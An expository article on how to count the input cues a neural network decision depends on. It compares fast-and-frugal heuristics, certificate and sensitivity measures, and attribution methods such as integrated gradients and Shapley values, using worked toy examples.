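# Measuring how many input cues a neural network decision depends on

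## What it means for a decision to depend on few cues

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Although the whole input enters the calculation, a particular output may depend on only one or two parts of it, or on hundreds of parts weighed together, and the output alone does not show which. Psychologists, complexity theorists and machine-learning researchers have devised ways to measure this number. Their measures often give different results for the same decision, largely because they count different things.

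A *cue* is any piece of the input that could affect the decision, such as a word, a patch of an image, a column of a table or a concept. The *policy* is the rule by which a trained network turns inputs into choices, such as actions, labels or next words. A decision is *frugal* if a few of the available cues settle it. It is *compensatory* if several weaker cues can together outweigh a stronger one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) lists bias detection, debugging and anomaly detection among the uses of small sets of cues that settle or overturn a prediction.

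### Three rules from research on human judgment

The vocabulary of frugal and compensatory decisions comes from psychology. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) studied the quiz question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They described 83 cities by nine yes/no cues, such as whether the city has a soccer team in the top league or is home to a university. A cue *discriminates* between two cities if one has a positive value on it and the other does not. The *validity* of a cue is the share of discriminating pairs in which it points to the larger city. The soccer team cue has a validity of 87%. Being the national capital has a validity of 100%, but it discriminates in only 2% of pairs because there is only one capital.

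Their rule, take-the-best, runs as follows.

1. If the person recognises only one of the two cities, choose that city. If the person recognises neither, guess.
2. If the person recognises both, look up the most valid cue for each city.
3. If that cue discriminates, stop and choose the city with the positive value.
4. If it does not, move to the next most valid cue and repeat. If no cue discriminates, guess.

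Tallying ignores the order of the cues. A person who tallies counts the positive cues for each city and picks the city with more. The weighted sum also adds up all the cues, but it first multiplies each one by a weight, such as its validity, so that stronger cues count for more.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein give an example in which the rules choose different cities. Someone recognises both cities, but city *a* has a positive value on the best cue (validity 0.9), while city *b* has positive values on the next two (0.8 and 0.7). Take-the-best stops at the best cue and picks *a*. Tallying, which counts recognition as one more cue, gives *a* two points and *b* three, so it picks *b*. Weighting each point by validity, with recognition worth 0.8, also favours *b*, by 2.3 to 1.7. In both cases the two weaker cues together outweigh the stronger one, which is what compensation means. Under take-the-best,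 weaker cues could not outweigh it, however many there were. The deciding cue may still change from one pair of cities to the next, because the best cue often fails to discriminate between them.

Take-the-best and tallying are both special cases of the weighted sum. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes and tests theories of human choice. One of the theories it produced raises each cue's validity to a power and uses the result as the cue's weight. An exponent of 0 makes all weights equal, which is tallying. An exponent of 1 leaves the validities as they are. A large exponent makes the weights so unequal that the sum behaves like take-the-best. With validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, an exponent of 5 is enough, because the first cue gets a weight of 0.590 while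 the other three add up to 0.574, and each later cue likewise outweighs all the cues after it. So whether a weighted sum is compensatory depends on the relative sizes of its weights.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein distinguished take-the-best from neural networks, which they described as compensatory in nature. That description may fit how networks usually behave, but it is too strong as a claim about what they can do. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, treat neural networks as continuous generalisations of Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. They note that a standard kind of network with weights of only −1, 0 and 1 can emulate a circuit of comparable width and depth. A network can therefore implement either a rule that relies on one cue and ignores the rest or a vote among cues, so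 one has to measure which of these a given trained network has learned.

### Looking cues up and depending on them

With people, an experimenter can hide the cues and record which ones each person uncovers before choosing. Todd (2005), in *how much information*, cites a study in which apartment hunters were satisfied with checking 6 of the 25 available cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein counted cues in the same way for simulated people comparing pairs of cities. Each pair had 20 cue values, ten per city including recognition. Take-the-best used 5.9 of them on average, while the rules that add up all the cues always used 20.

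An ordinary network runs every number in the input through its weights each time, even when the first few pixels are decisive, so a record of the cues it processed would list all of them. Its output can still *depend* on few cues, meaning that the others could have been different without changing the output.

A decision procedure can look up a cue without its decision depending on that cue. The weighted sum with steep weights reads every cue, but the first one that discriminates determines its decision. People can sometimes read very few cues and lose nothing by it. Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, give the example of the 1992 US Olympic basketball team, where the first five names on the roster were enough to predict who would win. They then tested, for cities in Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, whether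 considering all the other cues would change a decision based on the first discriminating cue. A change was unlikely when the early cues carried more information than the later ones and the later ones tended to agree with them, and often both conditions were necessary.

In such an environment, a person who reads one cue and a person who weighs them all will give the same answer to most questions. They will also be about equally accurate. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulations, take-the-best and weighted tallying both averaged 65.8% correct across all levels of knowledge, and plain tallying averaged 65.6%. A record of a network's answers on ordinary inputs, however long, may therefore fit a one-cue policy and a many-cue policy about equally well. Telling them apart requires changing the cues and observing the output.

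Take-the-best is also hard to apply to networks unchanged, because network inputs are mostly numbers on a fine scale, and two inputs almost never have exactly the same value at any position. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* that the first real-valued cue will practically always discriminate, unless one sets a threshold below which a difference does not count. Without a threshold, take-the-best would usually decide between two photographs after comparing a single pixel.

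When a language model writes out its reasoning, the text seems to provide a look-up record again. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) treats the number of written reasoning steps as the number of cues the model has integrated. This count is easy to obtain, and an experimenter can set it through the prompt. But the paper also cites work showing that models often don't derive their answers from the reasoning they write. The number of steps measures the length of the text, not how much the answer depends on each step.

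### Four rules over eleven cues

Dependence is about what would happen if cues changed, so it helps to work through policies simple enough that we know the answer. The four policies here each turn eleven yes-or-no cues into a single yes or no.

- "Any yes" outputs yes if at least one cue is yes.
- "All yes" outputs yes only if every cue is yes.
- "Majority" outputs yes if six or more cues are yes.
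- "Best cue first" gives the cues weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/2048, and outputs yes if the yes cues weigh more than the no cues.

When every cue indicates yes, all four rules output yes. That output alone doesn't show which rule was used or how many cues the decision depends on.

One reasonable reading is to look for the smallest *sufficient subset*. A set of cues is sufficient if holding those cues at their present values keeps the decision unchanged whatever values the remaining cues take. Another is to look for the smallest set of cues whose reversal, from yes to no, flips the decision. A third is to reverse each cue on its own, put it back, and count how many of these eleven single reversals flip the decision. The results are these:

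| Rule | Smallest sufficient subset | Smallest set whose reversal flips the decision | Cues that flip it when reversed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any yes | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| All yes | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Majority | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Best cue first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Any yes", "all yes" and "majority" each output yes when at least *k* of the eleven cues are yes, with *k* equal to 1, 11 and 6 respectively. Holding any *k* cues at yes guarantees the output, but holding only *k* − 1 does not, because all the others might turn to no. When all eleven cues are yes, flipping the output means reducing the number of yes cues to *k* − 1, which takes 12 − *k* reversals. The sizes of the smallest sufficient subset and the smallest flipping set therefore add up to 12, so decisions that can be secured with fewer cues take more reversals to flip. A single reversal is enough only when *k* is 11, in which case reversing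 any cue flips the output.

"Best cue first" avoids the trade-off. The first cue has a weight of 1024/2048, which is more than the other ten combined (1023/2048). Holding the first cue at yes guarantees the decision, and reversing it flips the decision. Reversing any or all of the other ten never changes the decision, even though the formula adds up all eleven weighted cues, much as a unit in a network would.

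On this input, "any yes" is frugal in the sense that one cue is enough to settle the decision. But no particular cue is necessary, and all eleven would have to change to flip the output. Under "all yes", all eleven cues are needed to guarantee the output, and changing any one of them flips it. A report of "one cue" can therefore be true of both rules, but the two counts aren't comparable, because the first is the size of a sufficient subset and the second is the size of a flipping set.

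The zeros in the last column show that changing one cue at a time can miss every cue a decision depends on. This experiment finds nothing under "any yes" and "majority", so an experimenter who relied on it might conclude that no cue matters, when the rule uses all of them. It is also the most obvious experiment and takes the least computation, with only eleven extra runs here. A search for the smallest sufficient subset may have to go through many of the 2,048 possible subsets, and must check each one against many settings of the remaining cues.

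The three counts are logically related because every sufficient subset must share at least one cue with every flipping set. If they shared none, holding the sufficient subset fixed while reversing the flipping set would require the output to both stay the same and change. A cue that flips the decision alone must therefore belong to every sufficient subset. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove the converse, that a cue in every sufficient subset flips the decision when changed alone. They call such a cue necessary. On this input, "all yes" has eleven necessary cues and "best cue first" has one. "Majority" has none, because each of the 462 possible sets of six cues is sufficient and no cue belongs to all of them.

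A decision can have many sufficient subsets, and the number of cues a method reports can depend on which one it returns. A sufficient subset is *minimal* if removing any of its cues makes it insufficient, and *smallest* if no other sufficient subset has fewer cues. Every smallest subset is minimal, but a minimal subset may not be smallest. Suppose a rule outputs yes if cue 1 is yes, or if cues 2 and 3 are both yes. When all three are yes, cue 1 alone is a smallest sufficient subset. Cues 2 and 3 together form a minimal one, since neither suffices without the other, so a search that discarded cue 1 first would stop there and report two cues. This problem doesn't arise for the four rules on the all-yes input, because all the minimal subsets of each rule have the same size.

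### The names of these counts in other fields

Rules from yes/no inputs to a yes/no output are Boolean functions, and complexity theorists have studied these counts under their own names. A sufficient subset is a *certificate*, and the size of the smallest one is the *certificate complexity* of the function on that input. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, define it for a function *f* and an input *x* as

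A network *f*'s decision on an input *x* depends on few cues if a small set of the cues in *x* is enough to fix the decision, whatever values the other cues take. C(*f*, *x*) is the size of the smallest such set, meaning the smallest set *S* for which *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *y* that agrees with *x* on *S*.

Certificates have been presented as perhaps the simplest answer to why a black-box model gave the output it did. A smaller certificate covers more inputs, so it is a more general explanation.

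The *sensitivity* of a function on an input is the number of cues that flip the output when reversed alone. *Sensitivity versus Certificate Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2015) presents it alongside *block sensitivity*, the largest number of non-overlapping groups of cues such that reversing any one group flips the output. On the all-yes input, block sensitivity is 11 for "all yes" and 1 for "any yes", "majority" and "best cue first". For "majority", sensitivity is 0 and block sensitivity is only 1, because flipping the output takes six cues and two separate groups of six do not fit into eleven. Bassan, Huang and Katz call a set of cues that can flip the decision a *contrastive reason*. The size of the smallest such set is the minimum number of cues that must change to get a different answer.

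The psychologists' look-up count also has a formal counterpart, called *deterministic query complexity*. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) defines it as the number of look-ups that the best possible procedure needs in the worst case to find the output. For "majority" over eleven cues, this number is 11, because the first ten cues may split five to five and leave the last one to decide. Once all the cues are known, however, six of them are always enough to prove the answer.

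"Majority" on the all-yes input is equivalent to an 11–0 election, a well-known example in the philosophy of causation. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, note that no single voter made a difference to the result of such an election, yet it would be odd to say that nobody caused it. They give each voter a degree of responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other votes that must change before that voter's choice becomes critical. In an 11–0 election, five other votes must change first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. By the same definition, every cue has a responsibility of 1/11 under "any yes" and 1 under "all yes". Under "best cue first", the first cue has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0.

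Responsibility assigns each cue a score, as attribution methods such as Shapley values do. Responsibility scores need not add up to a fixed total. For example, if eleven voters each have a score of 1/6, the scores sum to 11/6. Wäldchen and colleagues distinguish distributing credit for an output among the cues, as Shapley values do, from searching for a sufficient subset, which is a small group of cues that ensures the output.

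### One decision and all decisions

Everything so far concerns a single input. A claim such as "this network decides on few cues" usually means more than that, and there are several ways to extend a count from one decision to all of them. One can take the largest smallest sufficient subset found on any input, which is what complexity theorists do. One can take the average. Or one can ask for a single fixed set of cues that is sufficient for every input at once. For the four rules, with all 2,048 possible inputs treated as equally common, the numbers are:

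| Rule | Largest on any input | Average over inputs | One fixed set for every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any yes | 11 | 1.005 | 11 |
| All yes | 11 | 1.005 | 11 |
| Majority | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Best cue first | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Any yes" and "all yes" were opposites on the all-yes input but now score the same. Under "any yes", 2,047 of the inputs contain at least one yes, and one yes is enough to settle each of them. Only the input with no yes needs all eleven cues. "All yes" works the same way with yes and no swapped. Both rules are about as frugal as "best cue first" when measured by the average, but no rule is less frugal when measured by the largest count. The average depends heavily on which inputs come up. If "any yes" were an alarm that stays silent nearly all the time, most of its decisions would need all eleven cues, and its average would be close to 11.

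Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that the fixed set, the minimal set of cues that is sufficient for all inputs, is unique, even though a single input may have exponentially many minimal sufficient subsets. The fixed set contains exactly the cues that are necessary on at least one input. Under "majority", every cue is necessary when it belongs to the winning side of a 6–5 split, so the set contains all eleven. This standard is demanding, because a network that used only one cue per decision, but a different cue for each kind of input, would fail it.

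Take-the-best is roughly a policy of that sort. In the "best cue first" version, each cue always points one way or the other, so the first cue decides every time. When the choice is between two cities, cues can also tie. Suppose the two best cues tie and the third discriminates. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this one-reason decision making, and the decision does rest on the third cue in the sense that only this cue points to the winner. But holding only the third cue fixed does not guarantee the decision, because either of the better cues could stop being tied and reverse it. The smallest sufficient subset therefore contains the third cue and both tied cues, which makes the count three. Each tie before the deciding cue adds one to the count, so even the standard example of deciding for one reason can have a count above one.

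### The unit of counting

The eleven cues were defined in advance, but real inputs can be divided in more than one way, and the choice of unit can change the count by orders of magnitude. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, searched for sufficient subsets in networks trained on text, images and genomic data. Ten words, ten pixels and ten letters of DNA are very different amounts of evidence, so counts in different units can't be compared directly.

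Even within a single input, the count depends on the choice of unit. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, or 196 patches of 16 by 16. If a classifier's output depends on a dog's face that fills four of those patches, the count is 1,024 pixels, 4 patches or 1 face. The pixel and patch counts are both about 2% of their totals, but the face count has no obvious total to divide by. Pixel counts also don't always convert so neatly to patch counts. A search over single pixels may find a few dozen scattered ones that suffice, while a search over patches has to include or exclude 256 pixels at a time.

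Wäldchen and colleagues use a small example that shows the step from raw input to concept. A function reads a string of eight binary digits and outputs 1 if the string contains three zeros in a row. For the string 01000010, three neighbouring zeros are sufficient for that output, so the decision depends on three digits. It is equally correct to count a run of three zeros as one unit and say that the decision depends on one thing. The string has four zeros in a row, so it contains two such runs, and either is sufficient.

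Grouping can even change which kind of case a decision looks like. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election with eleven votes in which one voter controls a block of 8, another controls a block of 3, and neither can split their block. When the unit is a vote, a unanimous result is the "majority" case, in which six votes are sufficient, six must change to flip the result, and no single vote is critical. When the unit is a block, the same result looks like "best cue first", because the block of 8 is sufficient and can flip the result by itself. If the larger block could split 4–4, the smaller block would decide the result, and its degree of responsibility would be 1/2. The count therefore depends on which changes are allowed as well as on the unit.

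That dependence is mild for yes/no cues, where one can try every combination, and severe for images. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that someone can often change a classifier's prediction by altering a small region almost anywhere in the image. If sufficiency has to hold against every possible change to the remaining pixels, the sufficient subset must cover much of the image, even when the object that led to the prediction is small. Researchers therefore often use a weaker requirement. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes subsets that suffice when the other cues take a fixed baseline value, when they take random values, and when an adversary picks their values. The number of cues counted for the same decision can differ under each definition.

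The question "How many cues does this decision depend on?" therefore has several correct answers, and a number cannot be checked without its definition. For example, "the decision depends on six cues" leaves the definition out. A usable version would say that the smallest sufficient subset under "majority" on the all-yes input has six cues, when each vote counts as one cue and the other votes can take any value. A statement about a trained network must also specify the unit, the kind of count, the inputs it covers and the values the other cues may take.

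## How concentrated the attribution scores are

Searching for the smallest sufficient subset is slow, so researchers often use *attribution*, which scores each cue by how much it contributed to one output. If two words out of fifty account for nearly all of the total score, the decision appears to depend on two words. But researchers can choose among several methods for computing the scores and several for summarizing them as one number, and these choices can greatly change the answer.

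### Scoring each cue

The simplest score is the *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes when one cue changes slightly while the others stay fixed. It describes only inputs very close to the actual one. For example, a smooth version of "any yes" lets each cue lie anywhere between 0 (no) and 1 (yes) and outputs 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *x*₁₁). When every cue is 1, changing any one of them leaves the output at 1, so all eleven gradients are 0, even though changing every cue to 0 would change the output to 0. Reversing one cue at a time also missed this dependence. A smooth "all yes" multiplies the cues together, so every gradient is 1 at the same input.

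*Integrated gradients* is a method that covers more than the immediate neighbourhood. As *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) describes it, the method adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. The score of cue *i* is

(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × (the average gradient for cue *i* along the line from *b* to *x*),

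where *b* is the baseline. Suppose the baseline has every cue at 0. At a fraction *t* of the way along the line, each gradient is (1 − *t*)¹⁰ for the smooth "any yes" and *t*¹⁰ for the smooth "all yes". Both average 1/11. Integrated gradients therefore picks up the eleven cues that the plain gradient missed under "any yes", but it gives the two rules identical scores.

Integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. Here that difference is 1, and the eleven cues have identical roles, so each scores 1/11. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) list this property as a requirement in their survey *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and warn that the scores depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

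*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Start with every cue absent, add the cues one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output changes as each one arrives. A cue's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is the output when only the cues in *S* are present, and there are *n* cues, the value of cue *i* is

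φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the cues in *S* arrive before *i*. For eleven cues, a computer can go through all the subsets. For longer inputs, programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample.

To compute Shapley values for the all-yes input, we set absent cues to no. Under "any yes", the first cue added turns the output to yes and gets all the credit for that order. Each cue comes first in one eleventh of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/11. The values are the same under "all yes", where the last cue added gets the credit, and under "majority", where the sixth does, because each cue is equally likely to be in any position. Only "best cue first" gives different values, because the output turns to yes when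 the best cue is added, whatever came before. The best cue therefore has a value of 1 and the other ten have 0.

### Turning the scores into a number

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, start by converting scores into shares. They drop the signs, so that evidence against the output counts as much as evidence for it, and divide each score by the total:

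*pᵢ* = |*aᵢ*| / Σ |*aⱼ*|.

The entropy of the attribution shares *pᵢ*, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, is 0 when one cue has all the attribution and ln *n* when *n* cues share it equally. Its exponential, exp(*H*), is easier to interpret because it is a number of cues, equal to 1 in the first case and *n* in the second. An entropy of 1.38, for example, corresponds to about four cues with equal shares.

The inverse of the sum of squared shares, 1/Σ *pᵢ*², also equals *n* when *n* cues have equal shares. Both figures are versions of the *effective number of cues*. They differ when the shares are unequal, because squaring a small share makes it almost negligible, while the entropy still gives it some weight.

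A more direct method is to rank the cues and count how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. The *Gini index*, which economists use for inequality of income, runs the other way, so a higher value means that fewer cues hold the total. With the shares in order from largest to smallest, it is

*G* = 1 − (2/*n*) Σ *pᵣ* (*r* − ½),

where *r* is the rank. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, uses an entropy rescaled for the number of cues, along with the fraction of cues whose share exceeds a threshold.

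The table below gives each measure for the four rules on the all-yes input. "Best cue first" has two columns because one can attribute either its weighted score or the resulting yes-or-no decision.

| Measure | Any yes, all yes, majority | Best cue first: score | Best cue first: decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse sum of squared shares | 11 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Exponential of entropy | 11 | 4.0 | 1 |
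| Cues holding 90% of the total | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

"Any yes", "all yes" and "majority" get the same numbers, although their smallest sufficient subsets have one, eleven and six cues. No formula for concentration could separate them, because the eleven attribution scores are the same for all three rules. Attributing a score instead of the decision doesn't separate them either, because the rules differ only in how many yes cues they require, and that threshold is a constant that adds nothing to any cue's attribution.

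The two columns for "best cue first" matter in practice because researchers usually attribute a network's score for a class (the *logit*), which comes before the final choice. The shares then equal the halving weights, and the measures give three or four cues even though one cue determines the decision. Adding more cues barely changes these numbers, which would still be 3 and 4 for a hundred cues with halving weights.

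A compensatory rule can also give an effective number near 3. Suppose three cues have weights of 0.49, 0.26 and 0.25, and the decision goes to the side with more weight. Any two cues outweigh the third, so this is a majority vote. Yet the inverse sum of squares is 2.7, lower than the 3.0 for "best cue first". When all the cues in a weighted sum agree, a simpler and better check is whether the largest cue's share is more than one half, because only then does the decision stay the same if all the other cues are reversed.

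### Small scores, units and averages

Real inputs have far more than eleven cues, and most cues get a small but nonzero score. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes attribution maps for images as strikingly noisy, with high-scoring pixels scattered seemingly at random. The noise may accurately reflect the gradients, which fluctuate more sharply as networks get deeper.

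Such a tail can dominate the count. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, one pixel might hold half of the attribution while the other 50,175 share the rest equally. The inverse sum of squares is then 4, the exponential of the entropy is 448, and it takes 40,141 pixels to reach 90% of the total. All three figures are calculated correctly, but the measures weight small shares differently, and with a long tail that weighting determines the result.

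Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, object to entropy partly for this reason. They work with time series, such as recordings of engine noise, and give an example in which many tiny scores make an explanation look more complex than its plot suggests. They also want a measure to account for input length. If two cues hold all the attribution, entropy is the same whether there were 100 cues or 200, but they consider picking out two from 200 the greater achievement.

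The Gini index rises when the input gains cues that the network ignores. This is reasonable for judging how concise an explanation is, but it is a drawback for counting cues. Adding eleven cues that "majority" ignores raises the rule's Gini index from 0 to 0.5, although the rule works exactly as before. The effective number stays at 11. The Gini index is therefore useful for comparing two networks on the same input format, but it doesn't measure how many cues either of them depends on.

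In Rezaei and Liu's main experiment, the concentration of the attribution scores depended on whether the cues were moments in time or frequencies. Any sound wave can be described as values over time or as frequencies, and converted between the two without loss. Rezaei and Liu put the conversion from frequencies to time in front of a trained network, so that it took frequencies as input but computed the same function. On the engine recordings, one attribution method had a sparsity of 0.58 over moments in time and 0.92 over frequencies, on a scale where 1 means that a single cue has all the attribution. Setting the high-scoring cues to zero changed the predicted class for 52% of recordings when the cues were moments and 97% when they were frequencies. So the network's decisions depended on a few frequencies, which a count over moments in time would have missed.

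Averaging attribution scores can also inflate the count. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations with scores of (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each of which puts everything on a single cue. Their average is (−0.5, 0.5), which has the highest entropy possible for two cues. Averaging over many inputs can have the same effect. A network that relies on one cue for each input, but on different cues for different inputs, will appear to use many. To measure frugality, one should compute the count for each input and then average the counts.

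### Testing the cues at the top of the ranking

Concentration measures rely on the assumption that a cue with a large score matters more than one with a small score. A more cautious approach is to use the scores only to rank the cues, then test the ranking on the network. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) do this in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* to define *effective complexity*. They hold the *k* highest-scoring cues at their present values, let the others vary at random, and measure the expected error relative to the original output. The effective complexity is the smallest *k* that keeps this error below a chosen tolerance.

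Effective complexity separates the rules that had identical attribution scores. If each cue outside the top *k* is yes or no with equal probability, and the decision may change in up to 5% of cases, then on the all-yes input the effective complexity is 1 for "any yes", 11 for "all yes", 5 for "majority" and 1 for "best cue first". "Majority" needs five cues rather than six because, with five held at yes, the decision changes only if the other six are all no, which happens once in 64 cases. A tolerance of 1% would raise the number to six, and 10% would lower it to four.

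The result still depends on how the attribution method ranks the inputs. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez applied three methods to a network that sorts news items by topic, using a 25-word item. All 25 words had nonzero scores under every method, but the effective complexity was 17 words with plain gradients, 13 with gradients multiplied by the input, and 6 with integrated gradients. When they kept those 17, 13 or 6 words and replaced the rest with random words, the predicted topic stayed the same in 77%, 75% and 76% of the altered texts.

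Six words preserved the topic about as often as seventeen did, so the higher number results from a poor ranking and doesn't show that the network depends on seventeen words. Effective complexity is best read as an upper limit, since another ranking may find a smaller group that does as well. The six words were not strictly sufficient either, because the topic changed in about a quarter of the altered texts.

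Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested a ranking at the last layer of the network. In a typical classifier, this layer computes a weighted sum of *deep features*, numbers that the earlier layers have calculated from the input. An ordinary, or *dense*, last layer gives some weight to nearly all of them. Wong and colleagues left the earlier layers alone and trained a *sparse* replacement, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they got an accurate layer with about 20 features per class instead of 2,048.

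They then measured accuracy with only the highest-weighted features, and again with only the remaining ones. They used the top ten features for images and the top five for text. Some of the results, in percent correct, were:

| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top only | Dense: rest only | Sparse: all | Sparse: top only | Sparse: rest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
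| Photographs of ten kinds of place | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

On the film reviews, the five features with the largest weights in the dense layer did little better than guessing, and removing them barely hurt performance, so it would have been wrong to list them as the reasons for the network's decisions. On the photographs of places, the top ten features matched the full dense layer, but the remaining features nearly matched it too. This resembles "any yes", where several separate groups of cues are each enough. On the toxic comments, neither the top features nor the rest did well alone.

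In the sparse layers, the top features were mostly enough, and accuracy fell sharply without them, as one would expect if a few features determine most decisions. The experiment establishes that a last layer can rely on few features with little loss of accuracy, but the sparse layer is new and separately trained, so the original network may rely on more. Each deep feature may also draw on the whole image, so even ten features could depend on every pixel.

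### Training that concentrates the scores

Changing how a network learns can also concentrate attributions over the input itself. In *adversarial training*, the network learns from examples altered slightly to cause mistakes. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) compares the Gini index of attributions before and after such training, keeping the baseline fixed for each dataset. Its experiments on image datasets supported the hypothesis that adversarial training concentrates attributions more than the standard alternative, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, at similar accuracy. This held for both integrated gradients and an approximation of Shapley values.

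The reason is easiest to see in a network with a single layer that computes Σ *wᵢxᵢ*. An attacker who can shift every cue by up to ε can lower the score by ε Σ |*wᵢ*|, so larger weights let the attacker lower it further. If a cue is only faintly informative, the attacker can subtract more through its weight than the cue adds to the score, so training pushes that weight towards zero. Strongly informative cues keep their weights because they add more than the attacker can subtract.

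In a deep network, the Gini index might also rise because adversarial training tends to smooth the gradients, and smoother gradients leave less scattered noise in the attribution map. This would raise the index even if the network still used as many cues as before. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to hold the top-ranked cues fixed in both networks and compare how many must be fixed to preserve each network's decisions.

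### Objections to Shapley values

Shapley values are a mathematically well-founded way to divide credit among cues, but critics argue that they can credit the wrong ones. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a cue irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no minimal sufficient subset. They show that irrelevant cues can have nonzero Shapley values and relevant cues can have a value of zero.

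"Any yes" is enough to reproduce the first problem. When cue 1 is yes and the other ten are no, cue 1 alone guarantees a yes, and reversing it flips the output. The ten no cues are irrelevant, since holding a cue at no never helps to guarantee a yes. Shapley values with absent cues reversed start from the opposite input, where cue 1 is no, the other ten are yes, and the output is yes. As the cues return to their true values one by one, the output turns to no only if cue 1 returns last, which happens in one of every eleven orders. In those orders, the last of the other ten to return gets −1, and cue 1, which restores the yes, gets +1. Averaged over all orders, cue 1 has a value of 1/11 and each of the others has a value of −1/110.

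Cue 1 therefore holds half of the absolute attribution, and ten irrelevant cues share the other half. The inverse sum of squares of these shares is 3.6 and the exponential of their entropy is 6.3, although the decision depends on one cue under every definition in the first section. Setting absent cues to random values gives almost the same figures.

The opposite can happen with just two cues. Suppose the output is yes when both cues have the same value, and both are yes. Neither cue is sufficient without the other, so both are relevant. If absent cues are set to their opposite values, the output starts at yes, changes to no when one cue is restored, and returns to yes when the other is restored. Each cue gets −1 in half of the orders and +1 in the other half, so both Shapley values are zero.

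One reply is to treat every absent cue as a "no". The ten "no" cues in the first example then never change, so cue 1 gets all the credit. This works for "any yes" because "no" is a natural neutral value there, but it isn't obvious what the neutral value of a pixel or a word would be. Another reply is to keep Shapley's formula but change the payoff, so that *v*(*S*) is 1 if *S* is a sufficient subset and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant cue then never changes the payoff, so its Shapley value is always zero. But this requires finding out which subsets are sufficient, which takes a lot of computation and is the problem attribution was supposed to avoid.

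Shapley values measure how each cue shifts the output on average over states in which only some of the cues are known. The negative values are correct in that sense, because a cue that is "no" makes a "yes" output less likely when the other cues are unknown. But an average shift isn't a count of the cues a decision depends on. Even the sufficiency payoff gives each cue 1/11 under "any yes" on the all-yes input, where a single cue is enough.

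*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader objection. It considers methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, that have two properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, and the attribution for two models added together is the sum of their attributions. The paper proves that for sufficiently rich classes of models, including neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model responds to a change in a cue.

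Two models with a single cue, *x*, show how this can happen. One outputs *x* and the other outputs 4*x* − 3*x*². Both output 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the actual input *x* = 1, so the cue must have a score of 1 in both. But increasing *x* slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

The theorem concerns what could happen among all the models in a class, so it doesn't show that attributions for trained networks are usually this uninformative. It also concerns inferring behaviour from the scores alone. The paper recommends deciding what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model on altered inputs. Effective complexity partly follows that advice, since the scores only rank the cues and the network's outputs determine how many are counted.

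### Counting combinations of cues

A single score per cue also doesn't show whether cues act separately or together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

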